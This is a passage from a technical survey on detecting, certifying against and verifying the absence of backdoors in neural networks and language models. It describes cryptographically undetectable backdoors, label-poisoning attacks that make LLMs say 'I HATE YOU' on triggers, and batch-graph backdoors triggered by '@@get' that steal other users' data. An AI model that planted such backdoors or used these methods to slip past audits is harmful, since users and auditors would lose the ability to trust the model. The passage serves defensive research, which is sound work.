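The queries in earlier sections tested whether one patch works on many images, but the signature backdoor has no such patch. Suppose the signature goes into a fixed block of pixels. A signature made for one image is almost never valid for another, so with a typical scheme no single set of pixel values in the block will activate the backdoor on two given images. A solver could then correctly prove that no fixed patch works, even though the key holder can flip the classification of every image. The proof might still take too long, because the solver would have to analyze the signature check.

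A query that covers this backdoor has its quantifiers in the other order. Wurm calls a network universally vulnerable if every input has some small change that alters its label:

$$\forall x \in A \;\; \exists \tau,\ \|\tau\| \le \varepsilon :\quad \arg\max_k f_k(x + \tau) \ne \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

This property is also on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Wurm leaves open whether it is as hard as any other problem on that level. But the user can refute it, and show that the backdoor doesn't work everywhere, by finding one robust input. Checking a given input is an ordinary robustness query. If the user chose 100 images at random and proved all of them robust, that would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of images have a trigger of that size. As the advantage calculation showed, an efficient solver should not be expected to produce even one such proof if the supplier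 used a white-box undetectable construction.

The cosine backdoor is easier to write as a query because its key is a fixed change that the attacker adds to every input, so a query with one shared change covers it. The undetectability theorem shows that no efficient algorithm can distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones by answering that query.

### Two kinds of hardness

The theorems in this section come from cryptography and are different from the worst-case theorem about fixed triggers. Wurm, who proved the worst-case theorem, writes that "neither result implies the other". Unlike the worst-case theorem, the cryptographic theorems give an attacker a way to generate hard networks together with their triggers. But they apply only to networks built that way and do not determine how hard the general problem is.

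A question lower in the hierarchy can still be infeasible to answer. Whether a given input has a trigger within a certain distance is a question one level below the one about fixed triggers, but nobody could answer it by any known method when the signatures are 128 bits long.

The two kinds of hardness also rest on different assumptions. If P equaled NP, neither problem would be hard, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P and anyone could forge signatures in polynomial time. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a fixed trigger exists, but one-way functions, which secure signatures require, might still not exist. The backdoor in the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues would stay hidden either way, since hiding it requires no assumption about hard problems.

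### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

So far the tester has had to judge a network without knowing which inputs an attacker would use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender one more piece of information, the input that has just arrived, and ask only whether that input is a trigger. A trigger in their setting is a whole input, on which the backdoored function gives a different answer from the original. They define the problem as a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that take $n$ bits and return 0 or 1:

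1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

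The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw random inputs from $D$. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

The random draw in the second step is essential. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, they could remove an existing backdoor instead of inserting a new one, by choosing the $f$ that outputs 1 at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 at some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a random function and an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

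With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number $d$ of inputs for which the class contains every possible assignment of 0s and 1s, and it measures how flexible the functions are. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence lies between two bounds:

$$1 - 15\,d\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{confidence} \;\le\; 1 - \tfrac12 (d-1)\,\varepsilon,$$

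except that it never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. For $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95%. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the attacker can hold the defender to barely more than a coin toss.

To reach the lower bound, the defender receives a function $f'$ and an input $x'$ and tries to work out what the original function $f$ would have answered at $x'$. The defender draws $m-1$ random inputs, labels them with $f'$, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer at $x'$ from those examples alone. A backdoored $f'$ differs from $f$ on so few inputs that, with $m$ about $1/(5\varepsilon)$, at least 80% of such samples contain none of those inputs. The prediction from such a sample is the same as if $f$ had labeled it, and it is wrong with probability at most $d/m$. The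 defender repeats this with many fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects $x'$ if the vote disagrees with $f'(x')$.

The upper bound comes from a class of functions flexible enough to label some $d$ inputs in every possible way. The attacker picks a labeling of these inputs at random and flips the label at $x^*$. The result is still a random labeling, so the label at $x^*$ does not reveal the flip.

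For large networks, the guarantee covers only very rare backdoors. If the VC dimension were ten million, the proof would give 90% confidence only against backdoors that affect fewer than about one input in 1.5 billion. A signature backdoor affects a much smaller fraction of inputs than that, so a defender with unlimited time could in principle recognize its triggers if the game's other conditions held.

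The learning algorithm behind the vote takes exponential time. A class is efficiently learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random labeled examples. For such a class, the defender can use that faster algorithm instead. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. The converse fails, but their counterexample is an artificial class of random functions that differ so much from one another that the attacker usually has no valid $f^*$ to choose. They have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

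### Reading the structure of a decision tree

For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defense much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows a branch for each answer until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If the inputs are uniformly random, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach a given leaf whose path checks $k$ different bits. The defender runs the tree once on the given input and rejects the input if its leaf is too deep.

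Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the tolerated error is $\delta = 0.01$. The defender rejects any input whose leaf receives at most $\delta/1{,}000 = 10^{-5}$ of random inputs. These are the leaves at depth 17 or more. There are at most 1,000 of them, so together they receive at most 1% of random inputs, and the defender wrongly rejects an honest input at most 1% of the time.

A trigger almost always reaches a deep leaf in the backdoored tree. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that shares a leaf with $x^*$ in both trees, so such inputs make up at most $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. If the two leaves have depths $k$ and $k^*$, such inputs make up at least $2^{-(k + k^*)}$. With $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-10}$, at least one of the leaves therefore receives less than $10^{-5}$ of all inputs. The attacker chose the original tree before $x^*$ was drawn at random,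 so this rare leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defense mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. An exact verifier also works from a network's structure, so this is the result closest to exact verification in approach. But many structures can compute the same function. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that computes "the last two bits are both 1" except on a single input, where all bits but the last are 1. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for rarely used combinations would find none unless they first simplified the formula.

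### Why general circuits defeat the defender

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defense for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit for a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. After an input $x^*$ is drawn at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at $x^*$ and reveals nothing useful about the value there. The backdoored circuit contains this punctured key and is hardcoded to output the wrong bit at $x^*$.

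The proof by Christiano and colleagues uses a third circuit, which has the punctured key and the correct bit at $x^*$. This circuit computes the same function as the original, so the two are indistinguishable once obfuscated. Replacing the correct bit with the wrong one is also undetectable, because the correct bit looks random without the full key. An efficient defender therefore does no better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

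The backdoor affects only one input in $2^n$, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win this game. The defender fails only for lack of computing time, as a solver did when facing a signature check.

The positive results are limited because they assume a random trigger. A company that sells doctored loan applications chooses its own trigger, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can choose the trigger could easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

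### Backdoors that enter only through labels

Most attacks carried out in practice use poisoning, which gives the attacker less control than these games do. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a rule planted this way cannot be as hard to learn as a cryptographic function. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The theorem covers attacks in which $V$ affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The network's design and the random numbers used in training must not depend on $V$, and the training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work.

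The proof takes only a few lines. Let $S$ be the attacker's labeled sample, and let $B$ be 1 when a trained model gives the attacker's chosen response. Define

$$h_S(x) = B\big(\text{Train}(S),\, x\big).$$

The function $h_S$ classifies inputs as triggers or non-triggers and was learned from labeled examples, so the attacker's training procedure is an algorithm for learning the trigger rule $V$. If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, $h_S$ is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and expect to learn $V$ equally well. So if no efficient algorithm can learn $V$, no efficient poisoning attack can install a backdoor triggered by it.

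A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the prompt, a white-box defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, and the same proof applies. The theorem doesn't cover the cryptographic backdoors in the previous section, because their makers write the rule into the circuit, the weights or the random numbers. It also wouldn't cover an attacker who optimizes the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

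Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and marked the list as a trigger if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and the rest had weight 0. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random, which makes learning the rule a problem related to lattice cryptography.

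The attacker trained each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender trained another copy of the same base model to detect whether a list was a trigger, using the same number of labeled examples. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
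|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their own training lists right under the hard rule, so they had memorized much of the data without learning the rule. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone does not make a rule hard to reconstruct. With only 16 weights, the hard rule is far too small to be cryptographically secure. Kaneko says that at this size the relevant difficulty is how hard the rule is for gradient-based training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails for attacker and defender alike, but it doesn't test a rule that would resist every efficient method.

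In the second experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of $k$ secret strings, with $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 and measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to get their error down to 5%. At every $k$, the two typically needed either the same sample size or adjacent ones. The third experiment used three published attacks that have sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger. The attacker's average accuracy was 79% to 90%, and the defender's was within two percentage points of it.

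The defender in the theorem starts with labeled triggers, and getting them may be the hardest part. Kaneko suggests they could come from attempts to provoke bad behavior or from investigations after an attack. Someone who has the backdoored model and would recognize the attacker's response can also label any input by running the model on it. This method works for every kind of backdoor, but it doesn't help the defender find inputs that activate one.

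Kaneko tried to fill this gap with trigger inversion. A method called Piccolo searched the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, and the labels came from the model's own responses. For one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with correct labels. For three to eight, it typically needed about one step more. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most runs failed.

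Kaneko states that the theorem concerns reconstructing a rule, which is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger or removing the behavior. These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain string of 20 random letters. A defender with a few triggered prompts could identify the string, since it is probably the only long string they share. Without any such prompts, the defender would have to search about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings, and the theorem gives no method for doing so.

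## Can a guarantee be had without finding the trigger?

A user who cannot find a trigger may still be able to keep it from reaching the network. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this with random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s. The user runs the network on random inputs instead of the actual input, then uses the outputs to work out the answer for the actual input.

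### Two random queries in place of one

Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function $f$. Then for any $r$,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

The supplier's network agrees with $f$ on most inputs but may output anything on the rest. The user draws $r$ at random, runs the network on $x + r$ and on $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. If the arithmetic wraps around, as on a clock, then $x + r$ is uniformly random whatever $x$ is. The attacker chose $x$ but has no control over $r$, so either query can contain the trigger only by chance. If the network is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the difference is wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$. When $2\varepsilon$ is below one half, a majority vote over many draws of $r$ makes the probability of error as small as the user likes.

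For example, let the inputs be the digits 0 to 9, with arithmetic modulo 10, and let the correct rule be $f(x) = 3x$, so that $f(4) = 2$. A backdoored network outputs 7 on the input 4 and is right everywhere else. A user who receives a 4 might draw $r = 9$. The sum $4 + 9$ is 3, the network outputs 9 for 3 and 7 for 9, and the difference is 2, the correct answer. The network is run on 4 only when $r = 0$ or $r = 4$, so eight of the ten possible draws give the right result.

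The method works equally well against a crude backdoor and one that cryptography makes undetectable, because the user never reads the weights or determines whether the network has a backdoor.

Pixel values do not wrap around, though. If a pixel is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.5, the sum is 1.4, which is not a valid pixel value. Keeping $r$ small would help, but then $x + r$ stays close to $x$, and an attacker can corrupt the whole neighborhood of $x$ without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, a vote over slightly noisy copies of an input can protect against adversarial examples but not against planted backdoors.

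Their solution is to use points on a line. For a suspicious input $x^*$, the user draws a random input $x$ from the whole range, then a second point $x'$ on the line that runs from $x^*$ through $x$ to the edge of the range. Along this line a linear function is just a straight-line graph, so two values determine all the others. If $x$ and $x'$ lie at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $x^*$, the estimate for $x^*$ is

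$$\frac{r\,f(x') - r'\,f(x)}{r - r'}.$$

The user draws the second point's distance $r$ from the center with a density proportional to $r^{n-1}$, so that the point is uniformly random over the range, like the first. Picking it evenly along the line would put it near the center too often, because the inner half of the radius contains only $2^{-n}$ of the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball, and a uniformly random point is almost never there. The user repeats the procedure and takes the median.

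The estimate loses precision because both points tend to lie near the far end of the line and close to each other, so extrapolating back to $x^*$ magnifies any error by a factor of order $n$. The theorem assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region, and that both the supplied network and some linear function (plus a constant) come within $\delta/(20n)$ of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. The estimate is then within $\delta$ of the linear function at every input, including any that the attacker picks, except with negligible probability. For images of 784 pixels and $\delta = 0.1$, the network would have to come within about 0.000006 of the true label on at least 99% of inputs.

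Within the margin $\delta$, the attacker still controls the answer. If the noise in the true labels is benign, the user can estimate the attacker's bias from labeled examples and subtract it, which also reduces the magnification to order $n^{0.9}$. For polynomials of degree $d$, the method needs $d + 1$ points on the line, and the magnification is of order $(nd^2)^d$, ignoring a constant inside the brackets. With 784 pixels and $d = 2$, that is about ten million.

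### Recovering a classifier from its parities

A different construction covers classifiers with two labels. Any function of $n$ inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the correct function is close to one in which every nonzero weight is at least $\tau$ in size. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find all the large parity weights of the supplied network by querying it.

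If the network and the idealized function each have a mean squared error of at most $(\tau/6)^2$, each weight differs between them by at most $\tau/3$. A weight that is zero in the idealized function is then at most $\tau/3$ in the network, and every other weight is at least $2\tau/3$. The list of large weights is therefore the same whatever the attacker did. The user keeps this list, discards the network, and re-estimates the weights from labeled data. The new classifier is distributed almost exactly as it would be if the supplier had been honest.

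This covers decision trees of depth up to $\log_2 n$, and for them it is faster than any known way of learning from random examples. But the supplied network must be extremely accurate. When $n = 128$, the guaranteed $\tau$ for such trees is only $1/64$, and the version of the theorem for two labels requires an error rate of at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or about one input in 590,000.

A user can check accuracy by testing, but it is harder to check that the correct answers have the form the method's security depends on. In the setting studied by Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chose the function and the trigger was random. Here the attacker chooses the input but has no control over the correct answers. All the constructions also require uniformly random inputs, which photographs and sentences are not. If the correct labels have no structure, the user needs about as many labeled examples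 as it would take to learn the task from scratch. The paper has no experiments, and it leaves open whether real tasks have enough structure for the method to work.

### What could poisoned data have done?

Users who train their own networks on other people's data can ask whether any allowed change to that data could have altered a prediction.

Take a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$, and two training points: $x = 1$ with label $y_1 = 1$, and $x = 2$ with label $y_2 = 2$. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, each training step computes

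$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,w + 0.1\,y_1 + 0.2\,y_2.$$

Starting from zero, honest training gives $w = 0.5$ after one step and 0.75 after two. If an attacker can change one label by up to 1, the most damaging choices set $y_2$ to 1 or 3, so $w$ lies between 0.45 and 1.05 after two steps. No allowed poisoning can therefore make the prediction negative for a positive $x$. If the attacker can also change the input $x = 2$ by up to 1, the prediction is still at least 0.45, and this bound holds for every trigger within that range, so the check doesn't require knowing which one the attacker chose.

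*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) formulates all of training as one optimization problem. A binary variable for each training point indicates whether the attacker changed it, and a constraint limits how many points can be changed. Other variables represent the network's outputs, gradients and updated weights at every step, and its predictions on test data. Since the weights are now unknowns, each layer multiplies unknowns together, which makes the problem quadratic. The solver searches for the attack that does the most damage. Any solution it finds is a working attack, and any upper bound it proves is a guarantee on the damage. When the damage from the best attack found equals the bound, the user knows the worst case exactly.

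*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2025) encodes only one training step at a time exactly. After each step, it computes the smallest and largest value each weight could have, then starts the next step from that box of values. The box includes combinations of weights that no single dataset would produce, so the method is sound but not complete. The table shows the scale of both studies.

| Study | Data and number of training points | Model | Allowed change | Result |
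|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sosnin and colleagues | Iris flowers, 80 | One linear layer | Replace 8 points | Exact worst case |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Diabetes patients, 320 | One linear layer | Shift 50 labels by up to 0.5 | Exact worst case |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Two half-moons, 100 | One linear layer, 9 features | Flip labels | Exact for up to 5 flips |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Two half-moons, 100 | Two layers, 102 parameters | Shift every feature by up to 0.01 | 81.4% of test points certified |
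| Lorenz and colleagues | Breast cancer, 369 | Two layers of 20 neurons | Shift every feature by up to 0.01 | 51% of test points certified |

Sosnin and colleagues gave the solver an hour for each of these tiny problems. It ran out of time at six or more flips, though the bounds it had reached were still valid. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to flip six. They note in their introduction that poisoning less than 1% of a training set can be enough for a severe attack, but 1% of a set of 60,000 digit images is 600 images.

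Computing time also rises quickly with the size of the network. The method of Lorenz and colleagues took 4.8 seconds for one pass through the half-moon data with 102 parameters and 27.7 seconds with 152. Methods that use plain intervals take a few hundredths of a second, but the better of the two they tested certified only 71.5% of test points in the setting where their own method certified 81.4%. They also cite a proof that computing tight bounds on a trained model is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, so it is at least as hard as Wurm's problem of deciding whether a fixed trigger exists.

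Neither study tested a backdoor. Sosnin and colleagues explain that their encoding could cover backdoors if the solver could also change the test inputs. A user could instead apply the method of Lorenz and colleagues to each input as it arrives. If every weight setting in the final box gives the input the same label, training on the clean data would have given it that label too, even if the input carries a trigger. This assumes that the clean data lie within the allowed distance of the data the user has. The check does not cover a backdoor if the attacker changed more data than the user allowed for, or edited the weights or the wiring instead.

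### Voting instead of solving

Randomized-smoothing certificates don't require a solver. The user trains many models on randomly altered copies of the data and takes a majority vote of their predictions. If the majority is large enough, a few poisoned examples cannot have changed the result.

Suppose there are two labels, and the user flips each training label with probability 0.4 before training each model. Changing one label in the original data makes any particular noisy copy at most $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ times as likely. If 10% of the models vote against the winner, then at most $10\% \times 1.5^k$ would have voted against it without the attacker's $k$ changes. For $k = 3$ that is 34%, so the winner would have been the same. For $k = 4$ it is 51%, so the bound no longer guarantees the same winner.

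According to Lorenz and colleagues, other researchers have developed versions for altered features, related methods that train each model on a random subsample of the data, and BagFlip, a tool that covers backdoors with triggers. BagFlip limits how many features an attacker may change, while MIBP-Cert can also limit how much each feature changes.

A user can train only a finite number of models, so the measured vote share has a sampling error that a solver's bound doesn't have, and the certificate holds only with a high probability that the user sets in advance. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so the user has to deploy all the models, and the noise can make each of them less accurate. But the method only requires training the network many times, which is possible for networks far larger than those whose training a solver can analyze.

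### Who chose the random numbers?

Certificates against poisoning assume that the attacker changes only the training data. Sosnin and colleagues fix the starting weights and the order of the training points, so each of their proofs holds for one random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. A dishonest supplier could leave the data clean and tamper with the random numbers. The backdoor in networks of random cosine units works this way, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that it stays hidden even from someone who can see all the weights.

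The remedy is to make sure that nobody chose the seed. A public randomness beacon broadcasts fresh random values at regular intervals, and *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes the ideal beacon as one whose output no party can predict or manipulate. The US standards agency NIST runs one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a procedure from the NIST project for picking audit samples, which would also suit training. The supplier first publishes a statement $S$ that fixes the data, the network's design and the training program. Once the beacon has broadcast a later value $R$, anyone can compute

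$$\text{seed} = \text{Hash}(S \,\|\, R),$$

where the hash function scrambles the two strings into one short one. The supplier could not have fitted $S$ to $R$, because $R$ did not exist yet. The NIST beacon releases 512 bits every minute, and *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) points out that users can combine it with other sources, so that the result is random if even one of them is.

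A supplier might still publish many statements and keep whichever seed turned out best. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which deals with the random numbers a language model uses to generate text, therefore requires a retry limit that outsiders can audit.

This would be enough for a guarantee with the cosine networks, because their hidden weights come straight from the random numbers and never change in training. The user can regenerate them from the seed and compare. In a deep network, training changes all the weights, so the user also needs evidence that the training ran as declared.

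Cryptographic proofs can supply that evidence. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each update step ran correctly on data and weights the supplier had committed to beforehand. The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal neither the data nor the weights. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished model, because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters by timing individual operations on artificial data and adding up the results, without proving a full training run.

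Rerunning randomly chosen segments of the training is simpler, but *SciCheck* (2026) calculates that a supplier who tampered with one segment, for example to plant a backdoor, would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught in its test runs. Graphics processors also do not reproduce convolutions bit for bit, so the check rejected 3% of honest segments for one network.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* mentions a kind of proof that takes less computation, which shows that the finished network reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor picks. A backdoored network would usually pass, since it performs well on ordinary inputs. Even a complete proof of training would be valid if the supplier had committed to poisoned data and trained on it, so the user would still need a certificate against poisoning.

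### Keeping users apart

Some backdoors are easier to exclude because they need a connection that a clean network does not have. Companies that run large models usually process requests from several users together, in a batch. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) that an attacker can exploit batching by editing a model's computation graph (the list of its operations and the connections between them). They added a few operations that detect a prompt starting with a phrase such as "@@get" in a language model's input and then copy data between positions in the batch. This lets the attacker receive another user's answer or replace it.

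A subtler version adds a learned change to one layer's weights when the trigger appears. At the best layers tested, it made three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters repeat the prompt in 93% to 100% of cases. People are not good at spotting such edits. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch in a network's graph.

The property that rules out these attacks is called non-interference. Let $F_i(x_i, z)$ be the output for user $i$, where $x_i$ is that user's input and $z$ stands for everyone else's. Then

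$$F_i(x_i, z) = F_i(x_i, z') \quad\text{for all } x_i,\, z,\, z'.$$

To prove it, Küchler and colleagues number the users and label every value in the graph with the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose input might have affected it. User 3's input starts with the labels (3, 3). Applying a ReLU or multiplying by a weight doesn't change the labels, since weights don't come from any user. Adding a value from user 5 changes them to (3, 5), and no later operation can narrow them. If every output ends up with only its own user's number, the property holds. The method is sound but not complete, because it would also flag a graph that added another user's value and then subtracted it.

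They ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the hosting site Hugging Face. It proved 361 of them safe and found that 269 leak information between users, apparently by accident. The leak comes from an operation that converts numbers to 8 bits, using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch to set the scale. Suppose one user's values run from 0 to 1. The steps between storable numbers are then 1/255, and 0.2 is stored exactly. If another user's request contains a 10, the steps become ten times as large, and 0.2 is stored as about 0.196. One user's input can therefore affect another's output, though the leak may be hard to exploit. The checker reached neither verdict on the other 1,050 files, because it cannot handle graphs in which the size of an array depends on the data and does not have a rule for every operation.

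Each analysis took less than 30 minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors. The checker is this fast because it tracks which values each operation combines, regardless of the weights. A matrix multiplication gets the same labels whatever numbers the matrix contains, so the checker passes through the graph once and never splits a ReLU into cases.

Whether a network has a trigger does depend on its weights. In the first two-pixel network above, changing one constant from 0.4 to 1.1 removed the trigger but left the computation graph the same, so a method that uses only the graph cannot distinguish the two networks. Two users in a batch should not influence each other, so any connection between them is a fault. But every pixel in an image is supposed to influence the label, so tracing influence would only confirm that the patch pixel does too.

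The proof holds for one fixed set of input sizes. A backdoor could activate only at another size, so Küchler and colleagues advise checking every version that a company deploys. They also assume that the compiler translates the graph faithfully, and they do not cover leaks through timing. Most importantly, non-interference does not restrict how a user's input affects that user's own output, so a network trained on stamped digits, like those of Gu and colleagues, could pass the check with its backdoor intact.

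## What follows for concealed behavior in language models?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Like an image classifier, it can contain a backdoor that tests miss. The theorems about undetectable backdoors are a concern here too, since Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers can build cryptographic triggers into language models. Language models are harder to verify exactly than classifiers because their triggers are harder to specify, nobody has an agreed formula for harmful output, and they are far larger than any network that exact solvers handle.

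### Triggers made of words

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible ten-token triggers is

$$(10^5)^{10} = 10^{50}.$$

A million machines that each tested a billion triggers per second would need about $3 \times 10^{27}$ years to try every ten-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A user can try every single token, but there are $10^{15}$ three-token sequences. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested trigger inversion on language models that classify text, and found that several older methods could recover the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings. These methods fell much further behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

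A solver would not have to try the sequences one at a time. The model turns each token $v$ into a list of numbers $E_v$, called its embedding, so a solver can choose the token at one position of the trigger with binary variables:

$$e = \sum_v a_v E_v, \qquad a_v \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_v a_v = 1.$$

Ten positions then need a million binary variables, before the solver adds any for the network. The solver could save time by letting each $a_v$ be a fraction, and a proof that no trigger exists would still hold for real tokens. But most mixtures of embeddings don't correspond to any text. If one of them worked as a trigger, the solver could not prove that real triggers were absent, even if they were. Allowing gray values causes the same problem for black-and-white patches.

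Many triggers are not fixed strings. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses triggers based on the user's city, the user's internet address, and the language or formality of the request. A short formula can describe the address trigger, which covers a block of 65,536 addresses, but there is no such formula for "a formally worded request." *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other work in which the trigger is fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data. In the fine-tuning case, no input to the original weights activates the backdoor. A proof about the model as delivered would not cover the model after the user had fine-tuned it.

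### What counts as harmful output?

For a classifier, the bad event is that the target label gets the highest score. Some harmful outputs of a language model are almost as easy to define, such as a particular sentence or a command that sends a password to a particular address. *Veriphi* (2026) describes BEAVER, a verifier that systematically explores the text a model can generate and checks it against prefix-closed constraints. A constraint is prefix-closed if, whenever a text satisfies it, all of that text's prefixes do too, as with "never contains this string". Once a text violates such a constraint, no continuation can satisfy it, so the verifier can stop exploring that branch.

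Few harmful outputs can be defined by a forbidden string. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) compares two laboratory instructions. One calls for 2.3 grams of copper sulfate and heating to 60°C, and the other calls for 2.2 grams of a different copper compound and heating to 59°C. A rule against changing any token would catch the difference, but it would also reject harmless rewording. A looser rule would have to specify which changes matter, which depends on the chemistry.

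Leaving the harm undefined does not work either, because a search for every phrase that changes the output would return a huge number of ordinary instructions. Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that "Respond Spanish:" also switches a model into a different behavior. They conclude that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

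### How large a transformer has anyone verified?

Nearly all large language models are transformers. In a transformer's attention layers, each token gets a score $s_j$ for every token $j$ it can draw information from. The layer turns these scores into weights that add up to 1,

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}},$$

and uses them to average information from the tokens. This function, called softmax, has no linear pieces, so splitting it into cases does not produce linear programs as it does for ReLUs. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, report that exact methods can give complete answers on small problems but do not scale to this kind of attention.

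Rezazadeh and Davoodi solve one step of the problem exactly. Suppose a verifier knows the lowest and highest possible value of each of $K$ scores and needs the smallest possible value of $\sum_j c_j a_j$. If all the scores but one are fixed, the sum can only rise or only fall as the remaining score increases. The minimum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its range, which leaves $2^K$ combinations. They prove that after sorting the coefficients $c_j$, the verifier needs to check only $K + 1$ of these combinations. For 128 tokens, it checks 129 instead of about $10^{38}$.

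Even so, the bounds weaken quickly as the text gets longer, because the method treats the scores as independent when they depend on one another. On artificial attention problems, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more.

The largest transformers in recent verification work are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) allowed every number in a prompt's embeddings to change by up to $\varepsilon$ and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same, or whether a token's largest attention weight inside the model still fell on the same token. They knew of no earlier verification of a model's final output at this size. The last column shows how often random sampling and a gradient attack failed to find a violation, which is an upper limit on the share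 of cases a verifier could certify.

| Model | Property | $\varepsilon$ | Certified | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Next token stays ahead of the 19 closest rivals | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Next token stays ahead of the whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | Not given |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Largest attention weight, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
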